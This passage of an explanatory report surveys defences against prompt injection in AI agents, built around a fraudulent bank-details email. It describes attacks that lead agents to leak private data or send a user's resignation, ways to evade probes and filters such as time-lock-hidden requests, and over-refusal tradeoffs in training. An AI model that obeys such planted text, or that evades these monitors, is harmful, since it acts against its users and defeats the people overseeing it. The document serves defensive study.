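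For example, an exchange might have three windows that score −2, 0 and 3. Their exponentials are 0.135, 1 and 20.086, which add up to 21.221. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the weights in the table.

| Window score | Weight | Penalty if the exchange is harmful | Penalty if the exchange is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.006 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.946 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
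| Weighted total | | 0.09 | 2.92 |
| Plain average, for comparison | | 0.96 | 1.29 |

If the exchange is harmful, the first window's low score doesn't match the label, so its own penalty is large. But its weight is so small that it adds only about 0.014 to the total, and training therefore does little to raise the probe's score for the opening. If the exchange is harmless, the window that scored 3 is a false alarm, and the weighting makes the penalty more than twice what a plain average would give.

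The weights depend on the score itself, not on its distance from zero. If they depended on distance, the confidently "harmless" score of −2 would get a large weight, and training would again push up the scores of harmless openings.

The cumulative maximum in the first-generation system had a similar purpose. On the stored attacks, the softmax-weighted loss with smoothing performed better than both the cumulative maximum and the version that blends it in gradually.

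A probe trained this way should suit manipulation that starts innocently and becomes visible later, such as a friendly conversation that turns into pressure to skip a check. The loss lets the score stay low until the text provides evidence, which the text of the bookkeeper's email never does.

### Why the probe and the external classifier work better together

With every detector set to the same 0.1% refusal rate, the probe let through fewer stored attacks than the smaller external classifier and almost as few as the one built from Haiku 4.5. But it flagged harmless scientific questions more often, so it is better suited to initial screening than to making the final decision.

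Cunningham and colleagues then combined detectors in pairs by taking a weighted average of their logits. The probe and the Haiku classifier together did much better than either alone, while two external classifiers together improved only slightly on one. This seems to be because the external classifiers make similar mistakes. Their rankings of the stored attacks by suspiciousness agreed more closely with each other than the probe's ranking did with the Haiku classifier's. Averaging helps when one detector gives a high score to an attack that the other underrates, which happens less often when both tend to miss the same attacks. All the detectors were trained on the same kind of synthetic data, so the difference probably arises because the external classifiers read the text, whereas the probe reads the guarded model's internal activity as it processes the text.

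The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to measure the result, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. This matters little for the pairing of the probe and the Haiku classifier, because equal weights did almost as well.

In the final system, the probe monitors all exchanges and escalates any that score above a threshold. The Haiku classifier reads those, and the system combines the two logits:

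z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe gives an exchange a logit of 4 and the classifier gives it −1. The combined score is 1.75. With a threshold of 0, the system would stop the reply even though the classifier scored the exchange as harmless. If the probe gives 1.5 and the classifier −4, the combined score is about −1, and the reply continues.

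Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, scoring conversations without intervening. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 escalations. The system added about a fortieth of the computation that the single exchange classifier needed.

Anthropic also argues that a probe is harder to fool, because an attacker has less control over a model's internal activations than over its output. This is plausible, but a probe can still be fooled. Researchers have built inputs that make the activations look harmless to a probe, so an attacker who knows about the probe can design inputs to evade it.

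### Probes on what an agent reads

With a browser agent, the user is usually the victim of an attack rather than the attacker, and Anthropic handles detections differently. Web pages and emails reach Claude as tool results, the text returned when the agent opens a page or message. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes probes that scan these results for prompt injections. When a probe detects a likely attack, the system lets the task continue but warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user before acting. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a similar warning enters the agent's context along with the suspicious text and directs the agent back to the user's request.

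Stopping a reply makes sense for weapons information, because the reply itself does the harm. But a web page that contains an injection may also contain the information the user wanted, and ending the task would let anyone who can plant text on a page disable the agent. False alarms also do less harm when they trigger a warning instead of ending the task, so the operator can tolerate more of them. For the bookkeeper's email, a warning that led the assistant to ask her would be close to ideal.

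But a warning leaves the decision to the model that the email is meant to deceive. That may not be enough, because agents can represent a risk internally, or even describe it in words, and still take the unsafe action. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this problem. Its system also uses a probe to detect injections, but when the probe fires, the system writes the first words of the agent's reasoning about the danger and has the agent continue from there. This is a stronger push than a warning placed beside the content, though the agent still makes the choice.

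Anthropic has disclosed part of how it trains its probes. It keeps a library of injection attacks collected from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library, which it draws on when training later models and the deployed safeguards. The company first deployed the probes with Claude Opus 4.5 and has since widened the range of attacks they cover.

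The announcement doesn't describe the browser probes' architecture, the harmless examples in their training data, their threshold or their false positive rate. It doesn't specify that they read activations, although that is what "probe" usually means in this field. It also doesn't mention a constitution or show that the training data was generated from written rules, even though the probes come from the company that invented constitutional classifiers.

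When Anthropic describes what the probes look for, it mostly mentions commands and the ways they are disguised. In November 2025, it said its classifiers detect hostile commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive parts of a web page. It mentioned authority and urgency in the same account, but in the passage on training Claude itself. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic says that the probes flag content that "looks like an injected instruction". It reports that adding them usually lowered the attack success rate, by amounts that varied widely between models and settings. These descriptions give little reason to expect the probes to flag the bookkeeper's email.

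### A check that never reads the email

In some products, Anthropic pairs the probes with a classifier that reviews each action before the agent carries it out. Unlike an exchange classifier, which reads the whole exchange, the one in Claude Code reads only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The system removes tool results because they may contain an attack, and it removes the agent's explanations because a misled agent may argue persuasively for the wrong action. The classifier is a Claude model that follows written instructions and can reason at length, so a good argument might persuade it too.

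In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes when it also read the agent's explanations and the tool results. When it read only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

A similar check on the bookkeeper's assistant would use her request to deal with her mail and the assistant's attempt to change a supplier's bank details to a number she never mentioned. Under Claude Code's rules, anything the agent decides for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the check might well block the change. It would treat an honest change the same way, because without the email it can't determine where the number came from. Anthropic accepts the loss of this context in exchange for resistance to injections. Little is lost in a fraud, because the email's explanation of the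 new number is false.

More context helps a detector only if the detector can use it without assuming it is true. The exchange classifier benefits from reading the whole conversation because the conversation shows what a disguised reply means. But for an email agent, much of the extra context comes from the person who may be lying.

### What probes learn about prompt injection

Google DeepMind has also put activation probes into production to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. These probes don't target prompt injection, but Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, a problem that would also affect any probe on an inbox or a long web page. If a probe averages its score over a whole document, a short harmful passage in a long text hardly changes the result. The researchers' new designs use the highest score, or the highest average over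 any ten neighbouring tokens, so that harmless text cannot dilute it. These designs handled long texts better but did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

Another way to help a probe with unfamiliar material is to follow the user's message with an instruction describing the classification task, and to read the activations at that point. Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that this improved safety monitoring on kinds of input missing from the training data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) applies the idea to probes for malicious requests, using a temporary copy of the guarded model's stored computation so that the conversation doesn't change. The instruction could in principle state a rule about manipulation, which would restore some of a constitution's flexibility.

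Several research groups have built probes specifically for prompt injection. One of the earlier ones, TaskTracker (2025), compares a model's activations before and after it reads outside text and looks for signs that the model has drifted from its task. An email about bank details might cause little drift if the model's task is to handle such emails. Other researchers have found that models internally represent injected text as coming from the role it imitates. If a model represents text that imitates a user's message as the user's own, a probe that reads its activations may make the same mistake.

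High scores on the usual tests are also weaker evidence of detection than they seem. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied six open models working as agents in AgentDojo. The usual test compares moments just after an agent has read an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. They built a baseline from seven numbers, such as how far the conversation had progressed and how long the latest tool result was, without using the model or the words. This baseline had a 0.91 to 0.98 chance of scoring a random attack above a random harmless case. A probe could therefore pass the test by learning when attacks tend to arrive in AgentDojo.

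They then tested the probes on harder comparisons and retrained them with matched harmless examples, including the same moment in a run without the injection and a harmless notice formatted like the attack. The table shows the median share of cases that the probes flagged at the default threshold.

| Case | Standard probe, familiar applications | Retrained probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Retrained probe, new applications |
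|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The retrained probe's training method also differed slightly, but most of the drop in false alarms came from the new examples. This fits what Sharma and colleagues found about the part of a constitution that describes permitted content.

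Of the four cases, the plain-text attack most resembles the bookkeeper's email because it has no telltale formatting. The retrained probe caught nearly all such attacks in applications included in its training, perhaps partly because AgentDojo reuses the same attacker's account within an application. It caught 58% in other applications. Even these attacks are easier to detect than the email, since they ask for something the user didn't request. The probe also flagged a third of the harmless instructions in the applications it was trained on, and such requests are common in a working inbox.

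Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple filter, which counts words in the latest tool result, on the same data as the activation probe. The filter distinguished attacks from matched harmless cases at least as well as the probe did. The probe did better when they moved both detectors to new applications without changing the thresholds, catching 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 38% for the filter.

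## The case for training the model itself to resist

Supporters of in-model defence argue that the guarded model is better placed than a classifier to notice when a request doesn't fit the task. It has the user's instructions, reads the whole conversation and everything its tools return, and is usually more capable than the classifier. When a request looks suspicious, a classifier can only return a score, while the bookkeeper's assistant could search her mailbox for earlier messages from the supplier, compare the new account number with last month's invoice, or ignore the request and finish the rest of her mail.

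*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds that an outside filter doesn't fix the model's underlying weakness. Current models don't reliably separate instructions they should follow from text they should only read, so if an attack gets past the filter, the model may obey it.

The guarded model's advantage shrinks when the user's request is broad. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises users of the company's browser agent not to tell it to review their emails and take whatever action is needed, which is almost exactly what the bookkeeper told her assistant to do. OpenAI explains that this much latitude makes it easier for malicious content to influence the agent.

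### What a weaker filter cannot work out

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, formalize the argument about capability. They prove that, for some language models, a filter much faster than the model cannot tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The result holds even if the filter's developers can query the model while training the filter, but it assumes that the filter cannot read the model's internals and must let innocent prompts through.

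The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. The puzzle in the main proof is to compute

r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two secret primes, r is a random number, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times in a row. Cryptographers assume that there is no faster way and that extra computers don't help. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With toy numbers, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. A solver squares ten times and arrives at 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder, 4, and gets the same answer from 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a large t, the maker's advantage becomes enormous.

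In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request with such a puzzle and hides it in a prompt that looks innocent. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and then carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it can't tell the prompt from any other.

Further theorems show that much more powerful prompt filters also fail if the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key, and that filters that reword prompts instead of rejecting them can fail too. For filters that read both the prompt and the reply, Ball and colleagues construct a model whose harmful replies look harmless to any efficient filter, even one that runs longer than the model. They conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment.

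These theorems show what is possible, but they don't measure the share of attacks that a real classifier misses. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, since it looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. They answer that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real thefts, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a reason for caution about filters, but not evidence that anyone could build such an attack on an ordinary chatbot.

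The main theorem also doesn't apply to classifiers about as powerful as the guarded model or to probes on the model's activations, both of which are in use. The theorem about replies matters only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues note that building an output filter is trivial otherwise.

The theorems also don't show that training the model would work better. In the theorem about replies, the model has no more access to the facts about harm than the filter does. The bookkeeper's assistant similarly lacks facts about the email's sender.

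### Rewarding the model for resisting

Developers build resistance largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. Anthropic places prompt injections in simulated web content and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply. Some of these injections look authoritative or urgent, so the training directly addresses social engineering.

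Anthropic also uses its library of past attacks in this training. It tested two models against attacks from professional red-teamers, with no probes or classifiers in place. Of the attacks that reached each model, 17.6% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against the later Opus 5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

A library of attacks grows only when someone finds a new one. OpenAI automated the search for attacks on its Atlas browser agent by using reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. The attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would have reasoned and acted. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. It has an advantage over outside attackers because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's reasoning.

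OpenAI reports that this attacker led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps and found strategies that the company's human red-teamers had missed. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and had released it to all Atlas users by late December 2025. The announcement explains the method but doesn't show how well it works, because it includes no success rates from before or after the training. The company expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved.

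A model that understands the task should be able to learn to notice that a resignation letter has nothing to do with an out-of-office reply. Training for the bookkeeper's case would be harder. The developer knows which emails in a simulation are fraudulent, but the assistant also has to handle honest requests that look the same. If training rewarded only refusals, the assistant would learn to refuse every change of bank details.

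### Training on an order of trust

A developer can avoid some of these judgements by teaching the model whose instructions take priority. Wallace and colleagues proposed such a ranking in 2024 and called it the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's current version ranks the model provider's system message first, then the developer's instructions, the user's, and finally any text that a tool returns, such as a web page or an email.

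Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule formally. Each source i, from the most trusted to the least, allows a set Cᵢ of replies. The model starts from B₀, the set of all possible replies, and narrows it at each step:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any reply in common, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

The symbol ∩ stands for the replies that belong to both sets. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no reply satisfies both instructions, so the model disregards the user's instruction. If the user asks for an answer in French, the model can and should satisfy both.

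Taken literally, this rule would let the bookkeeper's email through, because no higher-ranking instruction forbids changing the bank details. A developer could add one that forbids changing payment details because of an email, and training on the order of trust should then help the assistant follow it under pressure.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI built their training tasks from simple rules, such as never using a certain word. Each task has a trusted instruction, an empty slot for a less trusted message, and a short program that checks the reply. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails fills the slot. It tests a draft message on the current version of the model being trained and has a limited number of tries to revise it. The model being trained earns a reward if its reply passes the check. The researchers used programs instead of a language model to judge replies because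 a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

One group of tasks discourages over-refusal. These tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the trusted instruction describes as not confidential, and a refusal counts as a failure. Without these tasks, the model's average score for resisting attacks rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. The part of a constitution that describes permitted content protects a classifier from much the same mistake.

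The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score for resisting attacks across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On a fixed set of prompt injections, its score rose from 44% to 100%. Guo and colleagues also had 127 people attack the models and revise their attacks after each failure, offering a bounty for success.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Success rate per attempt |
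|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Trained version | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Trained version, with a second copy checking its replies | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

This is good evidence that the training makes a model harder to talk out of a clear rule. However, the attackers worked on the same types of task as the training, and a program could check every answer, so the result may not apply to a different problem, such as a lie about who sent an email. The training also made the model slightly worse in ordinary use, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

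Other projects vary the training material. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason, before answering, about how the system's instructions relate to the user's. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a program for each to generate the preferred and wrong replies automatically. Both train on conflicts between the system and the user, so any protection against planted emails would depend on the model generalizing to a source it wasn't trained on.

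### How trained resistance fared against Google DeepMind's attackers

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini simulated email and calendar tools and a made-up conversation that contained a private detail, such as a passport number. The user then asked for a summary of an email or a calendar invitation in which the researchers had planted an injection. An attack succeeded only if Gemini made a tool call that would send the correct detail to the attacker.

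Three automated attackers developed the injections by trial and error. Two wrote ordinary prose, while the third also added meaningless strings of text. The attackers had no information about what any particular conversation would contain, so each injection had to work across many conversations. The researchers reported the best injection from each attacker, measured on conversations that the attacker had not used for practice.

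In every setting, at least one attacker found an injection that worked against the undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of conversations, and developing a highly successful injection cost less than $10. The researchers then tested eight defences separately on a calendar task involving a passport number. They first used injections developed against the undefended model, then let the attackers adapt to each defence. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attackers.

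| Defence | How it works | Attacks developed without the defence | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | The prompt describes injections and gives examples | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Marked text | Markers run through the retrieved text, and the prompt tells Gemini not to trust instructions there | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Another model rewords the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | An instruction after the retrieved text tells Gemini not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
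| Perplexity filter | A filter flags text that a language model finds improbable | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Gemini judges whether an attack has succeeded | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | A separate model reads the retrieved text and Gemini's response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | A separate model reads the user's request and Gemini's response, but not the retrieved text | 0.4% | 3.0% |

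The higher figure in each row is the better guide, because an attacker could always go back to the older injections. For the same reason, the perplexity filter and the retrieved-data classifier can't really be stronger against adaptive attackers, though they seem to be. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the automated attackers poor feedback, which makes the search harder without making the model safer.

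To train Gemini 2.5 itself to resist injections, the researchers generated thousands of successful ones in varied conversations and paired each with a safe response. They produced these responses using two external defences, running the model with the warning in place and then using the user-instruction classifier to keep only responses that ignored the injection and completed the user's task. They also used reinforcement learning for the same purpose. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show whether the resistance carries over to a new tool.

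| Adaptive attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prose attacker | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Second prose attacker | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Attacker adding meaningless text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate across the six comparisons fell from about 89% to 42%. The training almost eliminated attacks with meaningless text, but attacks in ordinary prose, which are closer to social engineering, still succeeded 41% to 95% of the time. A fixed test would have hidden this remaining weakness. On 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate was 92% for that model and only 18% for Gemini 2.5.

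Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced the worst result from 94.6% to 6.2%. Gemini 2.0 with the warning was already down to 10.8%, so the warning probably provided most of the protection in this task. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning may suit their simple setting, where an attack needs only one extra tool call, and that it could interfere when a user wants to share private information.

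The training did not noticeably harm Gemini's other abilities, which is a common worry with this approach. But comparing versions of Gemini can't separate the training's effect from other changes, including differences in general capability. Starting in early 2024, Shi and colleagues tested successive versions and found that large gains in capability did not bring similar gains in resistance, and that models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack. This weakens part of the case for in-model defence, because the skill that helps a model understand the user's request also helps it carry out the attacker's.

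### Newer training methods

Some later papers report much lower success rates for adaptive attackers. *SecPO* (2026) starts from Meta-SecAlign, a model trained on simulated attacks to prefer safe responses. Meta-SecAlign was the best-defended model available until newer adaptive attacks beat it more than 95% of the time. SecPO estimates how an ideal model would respond to each injection and trains the real model to match that response, using an automated attacker to supply harder cases. Across three adaptive attacks, the highest success rate was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign.

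*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) attributes earlier failures to training on attacks that came from a handful of handwritten templates. Its method rewards a simulated attacker for variety and trains the model to base its decision on the user's task instead of on text the attacker controls. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models tested.

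These results suggest that in-model defence can work better than it did for Gemini 2.5 in the calendar task. However, the methods' own developers reported them, and Meta-SecAlign's record is a reason to wait for tests using attacks designed specifically against the new models. The results also don't establish how such models would handle fraud that fits the user's task. He and colleagues' simulated frauds come closer to that problem, and the attacks in them succeeded far more often against some models than others.

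### When the persuaded model is also the judge

The main objection to in-model defence is that once someone has persuaded a model, the same model has to judge whether it was deceived. If the bookkeeper's assistant accepts that the email came from the finance department, it may find nothing wrong when it reviews its decision.

The self-reflection defence in the Gemini tests comes close to testing this. In an earlier test of Gemini 1.5 Pro, self-reflection caught at least 98.7% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, with a false positive rate of 2%, so a misled model can evidently recognise a deception afterwards. But those attackers had not prepared for the review. Adaptive attackers against Gemini 2.0 still succeeded up to 66.2% of the time with the defence in place, which means they found text that both redirected the model and passed its own review.

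Supporters of in-model defence can reply that training acts earlier, before the model has accepted the story. A model that ranks its sources by trust doesn't need to decide whether an email is convincing, only whether its source may give that instruction. A more convincing story doesn't change the source, although an attacker may try to disguise where the message came from. Guo and colleagues found that their model also became better at resisting messages that imitated a more trusted source, even though they had kept those attacks out of its training.

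Their human red-teaming provides some evidence that having a second copy of the same model check the replies also helps. The copy read the entire conversation, including the attack, yet the attack success rate fell from 11.7% to 7.1%. If the copy had always made the same mistakes as the first, it would have caught nothing. The rates correspond to about 31 successful attacks on 265 tasks and 19 on 268, so chance may explain part of the difference.

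Text that deceives a model can also deceive a separate classifier. In the Gemini tests, the retrieved-data classifier was a separate model, but it received the attacker's text and in the worst case let through 68.2% of attacks, about the same as self-reflection. The user-instruction classifier never received that text and let through at most 3%. Keeping the attacker's text away from the classifier seems to matter more than using a separate model.

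The guarded model can't protect itself in this way, because it has to read the email to do its job. Training can reduce the email's influence but can't remove it, and the model that may have been misled also has permission to change the supplier's record.

Training could still reward the assistant for checking every change of payment details, so it wouldn't need to recognise the lie. The check would have to use a source the sender doesn't control, such as a phone number from an old invoice. The check that the agents in *Agents of Chaos* tried did not use such a source.

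## The case for limiting the damage instead of detecting the deception

If accounting software holds every change to a supplier's bank details until the bookkeeper has phoned the supplier, she is protected even when a fraudulent email fools her AI assistant. Supporters of containment want much of an agent's protection to come from rules like this, which work even if nobody detects the deception.

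OpenAI made this argument in March 2026, starting from its observation that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering. A common recommendation is an "AI firewall", a classifier between the agent and the outside world that sorts incoming text into injections and ordinary content. OpenAI says these filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because doing so amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

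OpenAI's example is a planted email that outside security researchers reported in 2025. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests or report that anyone ran a filter on the email. The example shows that a persuasive injection can fool a widely used agent, but the only support for the claim about filters is OpenAI's word.

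The point about context needs less evidence, since the text of the bookkeeper's email doesn't prove who sent it. Even so, OpenAI objects only to using input filters as the sole defense. It reports that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses, and it expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would. But it says using such a model won't always be feasible or worth the cost.

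### An employee who will sometimes be misled

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can give refunds and gift cards. Some customers will falsely claim that a refund never arrived, and others will make threats. The employer gives the employee rules but expects some of the lies to work, so its software also caps each customer's refunds. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an agent as on a person in its position.

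A simple calculation shows why a cap can be worth more than a better detector. If n is the number of attempts, p the chance that each succeeds and D the damage from each success, then

expected loss = n × p × D.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bookkeeper's company receives 20 fraudulent emails a year and that each could divert $40,000.

| Defence | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss | Loss if every attempt succeeds |
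|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $40,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Filter | 10% | $40,000 | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| Cap on payments to new accounts | 50% | $2,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

The last column matters most against an adaptive attacker, who may find a way past the filter but can't use deception to lift the cap set in the accounting software. The cap has to cover the total sent to an account, because a deceived assistant could otherwise make many small payments.

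Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. The company says training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as agents get more access. Its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which Anthropic would have rejected outright a year earlier.

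The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reaches a similar conclusion from the way language models work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the NCSC describes these models as inherently confusable and warns that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. It therefore favours deterministic safeguards, meaning fixed software rules that don't depend on a language model's judgement, over just trying to keep malicious content out. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the centre's advice that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

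Not everyone accepts the comparison with a deceived employee. When OpenAI compared injections against its Atlas browser agent to scams, The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected that scams exploit human inattention and trust, whereas injections exploit a technical flaw that the developer has to fix. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users.

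The objection doesn't weaken the case for fixed limits, since a cap works whatever caused the agent's mistake. The NCSC recommends such limits because it considers the flaw technical. The complaint about responsibility is fairer when the only limit is a pop-up asking the user to decide.

### Tracing the email from source to sink

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from conventional security engineering, to decide where the limits should go. An attack needs a path from a source to a sink. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email or a web page. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool.

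In the bookkeeper's case, the source is her inbox, since anyone can write to it. The assistant takes the new account number from the email and passes it to the accounting software. The tool that changes the supplier's record is a sink. The payment system is another sink further along the same path, because the false number costs the company nothing until a payment goes out.

The company could keep outside mail away from the assistant, but the assistant would then be little use for handling mail. It could instead remove the assistant's permission to change bank details and have it only prepare the change for the bookkeeper. A less restrictive option is to let the assistant enter the new account number but have the software hold the first payment until someone has phoned the supplier on a number already on file, though this would also delay payments to honest suppliers.

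This analysis depends on knowing all the sinks. If the assistant can also upload a payment file directly to the bank, a rule in the accounting software does not block that upload.

### Safe Url: a guard on information leaving the conversation

OpenAI says that the attacks it sees against ChatGPT most often try to get the assistant to send secret information from a conversation to a third party. A safeguard called Safe Url tries to detect when the assistant is about to send out information it learned in the conversation. The system then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the assistant to find another way to continue.

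Links need such a guard because a web address can contain private data, and the site receives the whole address when an agent opens the link. This can happen in the background, for example when the agent loads an image, so the user may never notice.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. A trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that users might learn to click through them. OpenAI checks the exact address instead. A separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations or accounts, records addresses that are already public. If the address the agent is about to open is in that record, the address probably contains no private user data, and the agent can load it automatically. Otherwise, the system tells the agent to try a different site or warns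 the user before opening the link.

The check doesn't assess whether the page that suggested the link was honest, so its guarantee is narrow. OpenAI says it covers quiet leaks through the link's address but doesn't establish that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. The security blog Embrace The Red, whose author reported an early version of the problem to OpenAI in 2023, considers the new check a significant improvement but not a complete fix. Its post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* also points out that a safeguard helps only if every product team remembers to use it.

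Safe Url would not stop the fraud against the bookkeeper, because her assistant only has to write a number in the company's own records, not send the fraudster any information. Changes to those records need a separate safeguard.

### Checking the action instead of the text

Writing a fixed rule for every sink is impractical when an agent can use thousands of websites and programs. Some developers therefore use a classifier that compares the agent's next action with what the user asked for, rather than trying to determine whether a text is deceptive.

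*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* explains why it helps to compare the agent's proposed action with the user's request. The paper trains the guarded model to make this comparison itself, but its reasoning also applies to a separate classifier. An input filter scores the text the agent reads, so an attacker who wants a particular action can keep rewording the text until the score falls below the threshold. The rewording doesn't affect a check that compares only the request and the action, because both are still the same.

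This holds only if the checker's input excludes the attacker's text. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), an open-source set of guardrails for agents, includes an earlier action checker called AlignmentCheck. It gives a language model the user's goal, the selected action and a record of the agent's previous steps and reasoning. If an injection has misled the agent, the reasoning in that record may include the attacker's claims.

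*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that checks each action Chrome's agent proposes. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If it rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which then tries a different plan. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user. Chrome also uses a classifier to look for injections in every page the agent reads, so Google treats checking actions as an addition to filtering.

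Anthropic uses an action check in its browser agent, Claude in Chrome. Before the agent visits a new site or enters text on a page, a classifier compares the action with the user's original request and blocks it if they don't match. This check and the probes on incoming text together stopped nearly all the attacks in Anthropic's own tests. Claude Code's auto mode, which lets a classifier approve most actions in the user's place, uses the same mechanism.

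Anthropic describes how auto mode reaches a decision:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project.
2. For other actions, the classifier works out the real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges what the script does.
3. It compares that effect with a list of rules for blocking actions, such as those that destroy data or send it outside the user's trusted systems, and then with a list of exceptions.
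4. It considers whether the user authorised the action.
5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system turns to the user.

Authorisation is the hardest part to judge. In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, asking an agent to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

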